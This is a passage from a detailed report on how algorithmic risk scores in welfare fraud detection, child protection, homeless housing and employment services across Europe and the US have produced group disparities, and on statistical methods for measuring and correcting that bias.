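GIJN's *How We Did It* describes Amnesty's attempt to find out whether the agency's models discriminated. The agency refused a joint audit, saying that the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit them. It also said that it held no demographic data on the people its models scored, and that it kept overwriting its records of high-risk cases. If so, the agency cannot test its models for discrimination either, and it has no data to support any claim that their errors fall evenly on different groups.

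The agency maintains that citizenship is not sensitive personal data. Even if that is correct under privacy law, using citizenship could still put migrants at a disadvantage. In June 2026, Amnesty International (2026) included the Danish models in a wider report on whether risk profiling is compatible with human rights law.

### France: known weights, unknown results

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has used a model since about 2010 to choose whom to check for overpayments. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions and published it in 2023. In those versions, the characteristics that raised a person's score included a low income, unemployment, a high rent relative to income, and having a job while receiving the benefit for disabled adults.

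The group could use the code to score invented households, much as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam. But the group had no record of what investigators found when they visited real households, so it could not compare error rates. Race is even harder to study, because French public bodies generally do not record it.

CNAF has defended the model as a tool for finding payment errors, most of which are honest, and stresses that an inspector carries out the check. Error rates may well differ between groups. People on France's minimum income benefit must declare their income every three months, so they have more chances to make a mistake than a family with a steady salary. If the rules cause many of the errors, the agency could also reduce errors by simplifying the rules, which would spare poor families both the debts and the inspections.

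In October 2024, 15 organisations, including Amnesty and La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop CNAF from using the model.

### Sweden: a random sample for comparison

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, pays parents who stay at home with a sick child, and has used machine learning to select which of their claims to check. The agency refused to explain how its model worked. But Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data held by a government inspectorate on about 6,000 people whose claims the agency had checked in 2017.

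The agency had chosen some of those claims at random, which let the journalists estimate how common errors were in each group without relying on the model's selections. They found that the model disproportionately selected women and people who had a foreign background, a low income or no university degree. It was also worse at finding men and richer people who had broken the rules.

This evidence tests the reply about different error rates better than anything from the UK, Denmark or France. It does not fully settle the question, since a model can miss more offenders in one group simply because offences are rarer there. It also describes decisions made in 2017, and the agency may have changed the model since.

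The inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the model, as then designed, did not treat people equally. Försäkringskassan rejected that analysis as flawed. It has also said that its system complies with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit will receive it, whether or not the model selects them. Selection may not affect whether they receive it, but an investigator may contact a parent's employer or the child's school before deciding.

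## What have scores done in child protection, housing and employment services?

When agencies use scores to ration help, much of the harm comes from overlooking people who need it, such as a child whom nobody visits or a homeless person who never reaches the top of the list. In child protection, a needless investigation can also frighten a family.

### A call about a child

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse but lets it choose which other reports, mostly of neglect, to investigate. The tool supports only those choices.

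In Allegheny County, a call screener takes down the allegations, identifies everyone in the household and looks up their records. The screening tool then produces a score from 1 to 20, using data on past child-welfare reports, courts, jail and other county services. Race is not an input. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk" label and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to close the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

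The tool predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes this as the likelihood of "harm", but a removal happens only if the agency notices a child and a court agrees to act. A low score for a child whose abuse nobody discovers therefore counts as correct.

The score is also easy to misread. Each number covers 5% of the records the developers used for testing, so a 20 means a child ranks in the top 5%. *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that officials removed fewer than half of the children with that score. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. In one of the ACLU's examples, a caller reports concerns about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the family gets the high-risk label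 because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18.

### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

The best-known disparity figures come from researchers who compared three ways of deciding. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran their earlier study on data the county had corrected. The table shows the share of children whose reports led, or would have led, to an investigation:

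| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, but almost the same gap as workers had produced without it. The comparison with the tool alone is a little uneven, because under the hypothetical rule 58% of all children would have been investigated, more than workers investigated in either group. Still, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores high enough to trigger the default investigation. A stricter cutoff would therefore not have removed the gap, which is nearly 12 points even at this much lower overall rate.

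In the original study, the tool alone predicted removals more accurately than workers did, but in the rerun with corrected data it was slightly less accurate than they were. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was better.

A later study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), found a clearer benefit in 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county adopted the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or about 30%, mainly among high-risk reports. In the simplest comparison, the investigation rate barely changed for white children and fell by about 4 points for Black children.

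Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%. They used abuse reports as a control group for this estimate, because the county had to investigate those regardless of the score. They had no such control group for investigation rates, so that estimate assumes that the trends for Black and white families would have stayed parallel without the tool. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool. The published effects are smaller than the 46% and 73% reductions in an earlier draft, which the county quoted in its 2024 paper.

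Other evaluations mostly found results in the same direction, but with less certainty. Stanford researchers hired by the county estimated that the gap in investigations fell by 32%, but that result is not statistically significant, according to the county's summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). Their earlier evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023).

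The study with the strongest design, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), randomly varied whether workers in Larimer County, Colorado, could see a similar score. Access to the score appeared to reduce racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. But only about 4% of the children in the county's system were Black, so some of the estimates are imprecise.

The developers and the critics disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the tool-alone figures "purely theoretical", since the county never meant to use the tool without people, and they compare the tool with the human decisions it replaced. Critics worry about what would happen if agencies gave scores more weight. Logan Stapleton said in a 2022 news report published by the Pulitzer Center, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families." The ACLU adds that the tool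 labelled 33% of Black households high risk, against 20% of others, and that families can't change many of the records that count against them.

The evidence suggests that the tool, as workers used it, left the racial gap in investigations about the same or somewhat smaller. It does not support letting the tool decide alone.

Workers' discretion also caught some errors. In the tool's first year, a software fault caused it to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The screeners had other information about each family and evidently used it.

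Discretion can also reduce a tool's benefits. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. They explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for its present circumstances.

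### A national model that nobody could inspect

Allegheny has published far more about its tool than most agencies do. In one Latin American country, a model scores 3.9 million children every month and suggests alerts for the top 5%. The Eticas Foundation audited the model in 2019 and 2020 and delivered a report, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country.

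The score predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, though the government presented it as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The developers had tested five possible targets and chose this one because it was the easiest to predict. Many seriously abused children do not enter such a programme, for example because it is full or their case never reaches the agency. The model therefore identified children who resembled those who had entered one in the past.

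Its headline accuracy figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This means that if one picks a separated child and another child at random, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94% of the time. At the threshold for alerts, however, it caught only 73% of the children whom the state went on to separate. About three children in 1,000 were separated, so among 100,000 children the figures work out roughly like this:

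- The system raises 5,000 alerts.
- Of the 300 children who are separated, it catches 219 and misses 81.
- The other 4,781 alerts, or 96%, concern children who are not separated.

Some of those 4,781 children may still need help, so a false alert matters less here than in a fraud check. If a caseworker takes "94%" to mean that a child without an alert is safe, missing the 81 children is the more dangerous error.

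The model rated children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. The auditors thought migrant children were probably at greater risk but missing from the records, since many had no national identity number. The model predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for others, even though its developers had left out indigenous status. A child with a relative who had passed through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to be rated high risk, which may reflect real danger, past surveillance or both. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data contained none.

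These comparisons cover only predictions, so they do not show how often the model was wrong about each group. Outsiders cannot check the comparisons because the report remains secret.

### Housing by questionnaire

Many American cities have far more homeless people than subsidised flats. To decide who should get one first, hundreds of communities adopted the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions introduced it in 2013 as a short interview that a worker could give without clinical training.

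The questions cover topics such as where a person sleeps, emergency room visits, time in jail, violence, drug use and mental illness. Most "yes" answers that indicate a risk add a point. The version for single adults has a maximum score of 17. The recommendation is permanent housing with support for a score of 8 or more, shorter-term help with rent for a score from 4 to 7, and no housing programme for a lower score.

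The interview score depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger. Suppose Carl and Dana have equal needs and would each score 9 if they answered every question fully. Carl does, but Dana leaves out her drug use, a mental illness and a recent fight because she fears that admitting to them will bring in the police or make her lose custody of a child. She scores 6. The questionnaire recommends permanent housing for Carl and temporary help with rent for Dana.

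If one racial group has more reason to distrust officials, this kind of silence will produce a racial disparity. In 2019 C4 Innovations, an American research and training organisation, analysed scores from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington and found that people of colour received lower scores on average than white people. Most sections of the questionnaire covered problems that white people were more likely to report. The news organisation The Markup found a similar pattern in Los Angeles in 2023, where Black people were less likely than white people to get the highest-priority scores. Neither analysis had an independent measure of need, so the lower scores don't prove that the tool underestimated their need. But the evidence about which questions people answer "yes" to makes underestimation plausible.

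Caseworkers noticed that some clients in obvious need scored too low. Some caseworkers have told researchers and reporters that they reworded questions, coached clients on how to answer, or adjusted the answers. These accounts show that caseworkers do this, but not how often.

Such adjustments can make a score more accurate or less. If Dana's caseworker knows her history and restores the three missing points, her score becomes accurate. But if Carl's caseworker also adds two points to help him, his score rises to 11. Because flats are limited, the score needed to get one rises when enough caseworkers do this. If it reaches 10, Dana again misses out on a flat, even with an accurate score. A homeless person whose caseworker follows the instructions, or who has no regular caseworker, is even worse off. Gaming and disparity reinforce each other here because gaming benefits people who have a well-informed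 advocate.

In 2021 OrgCode announced that it would phase the VI-SPDAT out.

### From answers to records

Allegheny County had already replaced it. Since August 2020, the county has ranked homeless people mainly with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which draws on the same kind of linked records as the child-welfare tool. The assessment predicts how likely a person is to have a psychiatric hospital stay, go to jail or visit an emergency room frequently over the next year if they remain homeless. The county uses an alternative questionnaire for people with too few records.

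A worker can't add points to a hospital record, and Dana would not have to describe her illness to a stranger. The change removes the easiest kinds of gaming and some of the harm to people who don't disclose an illness. Changing the record itself, for instance by making needless emergency visits, would take far more effort.

But the records it uses in place of people's answers also have gaps. Someone who avoids hospitals because of the cost, or was treated in another state, will look healthier than they are. Jail bookings depend on policing as well as on a person's needs. A group that the police arrest more often may therefore get more help under this tool, whereas the same records can make an investigation more likely under the child-welfare tool. A county that tests only whether its housing model predicts these three events will not learn whether the events are a fair measure of who most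 needs a home.

### Sorting jobseekers

In the late 2010s, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work. Its inputs included gender and care obligations. The agency planned to concentrate training and other costly support on the middle group, reasoning that people with good prospects didn't need it and people with poor prospects would gain little from it.

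The model gave women a lower score than otherwise similar men because women had found work less often in the past. The lower score could help a woman by moving her from the top group to the middle one, or deny her a training place by moving her from the middle group to the bottom. In the second case, past discrimination by employers would become a reason to withhold help, even if the prediction was accurate. Austria's data protection authority halted the planned national launch in 2020.

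A more recent audit covers Barcelona Activa, a city council agency that matches jobseekers to vacancies using a commercial search platform called TalentClue. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

An employer sends a vacancy to the agency, which assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords and searches the platform, which returns a set of profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer makes the final choice.

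Looking only at the two ends, the process seems even. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists look different:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
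| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The disadvantage for women was concentrated in better-paid and full-time jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Spanish candidates reached a shortlist 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for those from other EU countries, though the data did not include language skills. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, were missing from the dataset. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them.

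The audit can't show which stage caused the disparities. The data contain no qualifications or work experience, and 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose how it ranks profiles, and the agency kept no record of the candidates the search left out. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts do the matching. This goes a little too far, since an analyst might know that a candidate wanted part-time work.

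The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates roughly halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%. If women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, that would have narrowed the gap to about 3.3 points, so it explains only part of the fall.

### Can better ranking make inequality worse?

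All these agencies rank people because they cannot help everyone. Two papers from 2026 argue that ranking people for scarce help creates inequality even without a biased model.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict priority, where an agency serves everyone in the first category before anyone in the second, with weighted shares, where each category gets a fixed part of the budget. People within a category have equal chances of being served, so any disparity between groups comes from how the groups are spread across the categories.

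One study applies two rules for allocating places to a large North American city's shelter population, with families ahead of single adults. Refugees are more likely than others to be in families. If the city can house only 5% of people, strict priority houses 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees. That is a gap of about one percentage point, but it means refugees are 26% more likely to be housed. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% reduces that advantage to 13%.

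According to the paper, strict priority can make relative disparities "arbitrarily large" as resources shrink. This happens only if one group is almost absent from the top category. In the shelter example, the ratio stops rising once only families get housing, and it would still be 26% if the city had places for 1%. The weighted rule would give about 140 of the 468 places to single adults instead of people in families, which is worse if families do have the greater need.

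Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, go further and argue that a more accurate ranking increases relative inequality. Suppose two groups have normally distributed needs with the same spread, but the average is higher in group A by an amount Δ. The agency sees a score, Y, that mixes true need, Z, with random noise, ε:

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

Here ρ runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for perfect accuracy. If the agency helps everyone above a high threshold t, the ratio of A's chances to B's grows approximately in proportion to:

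exp(t × ρ × Δ)

The ratio therefore rises with scarcity, which raises t, and with accuracy. The next table works this out for two groups of equal size, using the gap of half a standard deviation from the paper's simulation:

| Share of people helped | Perfect ranking: A, B | Ratio | Noisy ranking (ρ = 0.4): A, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.8%, 13.2% | 2.0 | 22.8%, 17.2% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 7.4%, 2.6% | 2.9 | 6.0%, 4.0% | 1.5 |
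| 1% | 1.6%, 0.4% | 3.9 | 1.3%, 0.7% | 1.7 |

The mathematics is right, but "exponential" makes the result sound more dramatic than it is. The threshold rises slowly as the number of places falls, so cutting places by 95%, from 20% to 1%, only doubles the ratio under perfect ranking, and the absolute gap shrinks from about 14 percentage points to about one.

The noisy ranking is more equal because it gives many of the places to people with less need. When the agency can help 5% of the population, the people selected by a perfect ranking have needs that average 2.1 standard deviations above the population mean, compared with only 0.9 for the noisy ranking. In both groups, fewer than one in five of the neediest people get help under the noisy ranking. Someone in group B with an urgent need would be far better off with the perfect ranking, even though B as a whole would get fewer places.

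The paper's tests on real data have a similar limitation. Moon and colleagues added random noise to existing risk scores for 583 families at a Toronto child-welfare agency and for American breast cancer patients. The groups' selection rates moved closer together, as they must when chance plays a larger part. In the cancer data, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of death than white patients. When the top 5% of scores were selected, the selection rate was 8.8% for Black patients and 4.5% for white patients. If the score decided who got faster treatment, this disparity would benefit the group at greater risk.

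The model also holds the gap between groups fixed as accuracy improves. In practice, a better measure can change the gap, as happened when researchers changed what the American hospital algorithm predicted. The argument applies best where the measured gap reflects something the agency should not reward, such as access to services or a caseworker's skill at interviews, because a more precise ranking then reproduces the unfairness more closely.

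Moon and colleagues suggest sorting people into broad bands and holding a lottery within the top one, which makes sense when small differences in score mean little. Choosing at random between two people who score 9 and 10 on the VI-SPDAT loses almost no information and leaves less reason to coach anyone for an extra point. A lottery between two children would be hard to defend if one is clearly in greater danger. Moon and colleagues also suggest increasing the supply of help, which lowers the threshold for everyone.

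## Can a biased model be corrected?

An agency that finds a disparity in its model can reduce it by changing what the model predicts, how much each past case counts in training, the rule for choosing a model, or the cutoff that turns a score into an action. It can also look for another model that works equally well with a smaller disparity.

Changing the target a model predicts can remove a cause of the disparity. In the tax audit simulation, predicting total unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits reversed the racial gap. But a better target may require data on outcomes the agency has never recorded or, as in the tax case, more expensive checks.

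Reweighting keeps the target but changes how much each past case counts. Suppose an agency's records show errors in 40 of 100 investigations of citizens and 60 of 100 investigations of non-citizens. It can count each case with an error as 1.25 cases for citizens and 0.83 for non-citizens, and swap those weights for cases without an error. Both groups then have a weighted error rate of 50%, which reduces how much the model gains from using features that stand in for citizenship. Reweighting makes the records more accurate if investigators were too quick to find fault with non-citizens, but less accurate if the error rates really did differ.

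When training a model, the agency normally picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes. A fairness constraint limits the choice to models that keep a chosen gap, such as the difference in false positive rates between groups, below a limit. If the limit rules out the best model, the one chosen will be less accurate. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that there are "a billion ways" to satisfy a constraint and that many of them may not serve its purpose.

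Group-specific thresholds are the most direct remedy. In the earlier cutoff example, where group A's average score was half a point higher than group B's, a cutoff of 1 passed 31% of A and 16% of B. If a training programme with these applicants lowers the threshold for B to 0.5, it will admit 31% of each group. But it will then accept someone from B who scores 0.7 and reject someone from A who scores 0.9, purely because of their groups.

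Applying different rules to different groups looks like disparate treatment. Chien and colleagues report that scholars disagree about systems that take race into account. Some regard them as unlawful disparate treatment, and others as acceptable with safeguards. The other remedies also require data on group membership, but an agency can limit its use of those data to building and testing the model, and then apply the same rule to everyone.

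### Why equally accurate models can differ

A less discriminatory alternative is a procedure that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Such alternatives can exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people.

Suppose an agency can predict errors in benefit claims equally well from how often claimants move house or how often they send in forms late. It has 500 claims from group X and 500 from other people, with 50 serious errors in each group. Members of X move more often because more of them rent.

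| | Model using house moves | Model using late forms |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors found | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, group X | 65 | 45 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, others | 25 | 45 |
| Share of X flagged | 21% | 17% |
| Share of others flagged | 13% | 17% |

Both models are right about 890 claims in 1,000. An agency that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to choose the second.

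Different models can be equally accurate at the same task but make different predictions. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists", and that the law should require developers to make a reasonable search for one.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how far a search for a less discriminatory model can go. When base rates differ, even a perfect model selects the groups at different rates, so equalising those rates requires some mistakes. But real models already make mistakes, which leaves room to reduce the disparity without adding to the total number of mistakes.

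Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness, U, as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight given to wrong selections. They prove that some set of decisions with equal selection rates is at least as useful as the model if the model's U is no higher than:

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ × n₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, b₁ and b₂ are their base rates (b₁ is the higher), and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. For two groups of 1,000 with base rates of 60% and 40%, and λ equal to 1, the limit is 0.8, which corresponds to correct predictions for 90% of people. For the Broward County data on COMPAS, the limit is 0.91, but the tool's U was only 0.30.

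This result refutes the argument that a disparity is mathematically unavoidable, but it doesn't show that an agency can find a usable alternative. The proof allows decisions based on each person's outcome, which is unknown when a real model is used. Laufer and colleagues also prove that no fast method can always find the least discriminatory option unless P = NP, although someone with full information about the population could quickly get close to it.

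They tested a simple search for a less biased model on Adult, a standard dataset. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the training data, chose the version with the smallest disparity on a second set of records, and measured its performance on a third. The more versions they tried, the smaller the disparity became on average, with no loss of usefulness. An agency with its own data could run such a search cheaply.

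Recent work on RisCanvi is closer to real use. Catalonia has used this tool since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and its ratings can affect parole decisions. An outside audit found that it missed many reoffenders and had significantly different false positive rates for nationals and foreigners. For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled records of 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as are currently used to train RisCanvi. They defined reoffending as a return to prison under a new sentence within five years, which avoids treating an arrest as proof of a crime.

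They then searched for simple scoring models with smaller gaps in error rates, and required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's score. The resulting models were more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller gaps, though the larger dataset may explain part of the improvement.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that if one model would refuse a person a loan and an equally good model would grant it, the person has grounds to question the decision. Singh and Castillo found that their models disagreed much less than the theoretical worst case. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but it will miss at least as many reoffenders as any single model would.

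Such searches are hard for outsiders to run. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward methods require the trained model or much of its training data, which agencies and companies rarely release.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct bias in a welfare model and released far more information about the attempt than most public bodies do. This evidence is especially useful because, as Galdón-Clavell notes, few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems exist.

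Caseworkers in Amsterdam review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

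The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, age and nationality, as well as likely proxies such as postcode. It also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual features.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labeled as "investigation-worthy" or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that this label was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

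The city consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates and dropped some features, including age, on its advice. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

To judge fairness, Amsterdam compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate, which leaves out people who really did need investigating. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The first model's results show how much the choice mattered:

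| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but it was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, since flags on them were more often wrong. The figures imply that officials judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data to be worth investigating. The table can't show whether that gap reflected a real difference between the groups or the officials' bias.

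The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. According to the Pulitzer Center, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups on the city's measure, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

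Internal tests also suggested that the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, promised fewer unnecessary investigations and more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did, instead of fewer, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

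The sources disagree about some dates. Lighthouse Reports puts the pilot in June to August 2023, while the register entry, which predates the results, gives April to July. Lighthouse Reports' summary page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, but this appears to be a mistake. The newsroom's own methodology dates the decision to late November 2023, and Pulitzer Center describes the council meeting that month at which the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

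### Why did the correction fail?

The extra investigations are the easier failure to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases need investigating will tend to give scores that are too high when it is used on cases where far fewer do. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold score of 0.56 was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city fitted its correction to older applications, so it may have overcorrected if the 2023 applicants were different. That explanation is plausible for nationality, because the corrected model started near equality and a modest change could have reversed the bias. It is less convincing for gender, because the city did not reweight the data by gender. The correction could still have affected women indirectly, as it did parents, if it changed the weight of features that differ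 between men and women.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. It would have wrongly flagged women about 22% more often, but the difference would not be statistically significant (z = 1.4). The real numbers in each group may have been different, so this example shows only that a pilot of this size could produce such a gap by chance.

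The measurements are also uncertain. Officials decided which flags were wrong, so any bias in their judgement would affect the results. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its earlier figures.

Amsterdam's experience shows that a correction can work on old data and fail on new applicants, but not that every correction will fail. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was wrong in principle because it used past behaviour to judge what people would do in future, so a better pilot result would not have answered his objection.

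Bias remained after the project ended, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In a later letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city said it would add random checks to its usual ones to find out whether human bias affected enforcement.

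### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

Fairness measures can all become more equal across groups at once. The impossibility results show only that they cannot all be exactly equal when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Lighthouse Reports overstates this limit when it compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another".

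Suppose an agency checks two groups of 100 people. In group A 50 people have made an error, and in group B 40 have. The old model finds 40 of the errors in A and 20 in B, and wrongly flags 30 people in A and six in B. A new model with better data finds 40 and 30, and wrongly flags ten and six:

| | Old model: A, B | Gap (points) | New model: A, B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70%, 26% | 44 | 50%, 36% | 14 |
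| False positive rate | 60%, 10% | 50 | 20%, 10% | 10 |
| False negative rate | 20%, 50% | 30 | 20%, 25% | 5 |
| False discovery rate | 43%, 23% | 20 | 20%, 17% | 3 |

Every gap shrinks, and neither group is worse off on any error rate. This is possible because the new model predicts better. Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it is more likely to shrink one gap while widening another. In Amsterdam, the city's measure and the false discovery rate already showed gaps in opposite directions, so it isn't surprising that one grew as the other shrank.

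### When the fairness measure becomes the target

An agency that has to reduce a gap between two groups can do so by treating the better-off group worse. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 people in one group and 50 of 1,000 in the other for investigation. If it flags 50 more people from the second group, all of them innocent, both groups will have a selection rate of 10%. But the agency will investigate just as many people in the first group as before, find no more errors, and investigate 50 more people needlessly.

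Amsterdam's measure has the same weakness, because the city could have equalised it by wrongly flagging about 40 more Dutch applicants in every 1,000. There is no evidence that the city tried to do this.

A disparity can also disappear because of the data an agency chooses. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that selects exactly the qualified people in one set of records and everybody in another. It has perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. A complex model can do something similar less obviously by memorising its training data. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask how an alternative is likely to perform on future applicants, not only how it performed on existing data.

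"D-hacking" means making a model look less discriminatory by exploiting the choice of data or models. If a developer tries 100 versions and reports the smallest disparity, part of that result will be luck. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and the remedy is to test the chosen version on records not used to choose it.

The choice of which groups to compare can also hide a disparity. Suppose an agency has equal numbers of migrant women, migrant men, native women and native men. It flags 20% of migrant women and of native men, but 10% of migrant men and of native women. Tests by gender and by migration background will both show no disparity, because the overall rate is 15% for women, men, migrants and natives alike. Yet the agency flags migrant women twice as often as native women. De Zwart warned Amsterdam about this kind of bias.

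An agency can also influence the result through its choice of test. A city that wanted to deny bias against non-Dutch applicants could have published only the false discovery rate from Amsterdam's first model. An agency could also test so few people that even a large gap would not be statistically significant. It can limit this freedom by choosing the data, groups and measures before it sees any results. Researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can deceive auditors about how fair a system is.

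### New York City's hiring audits

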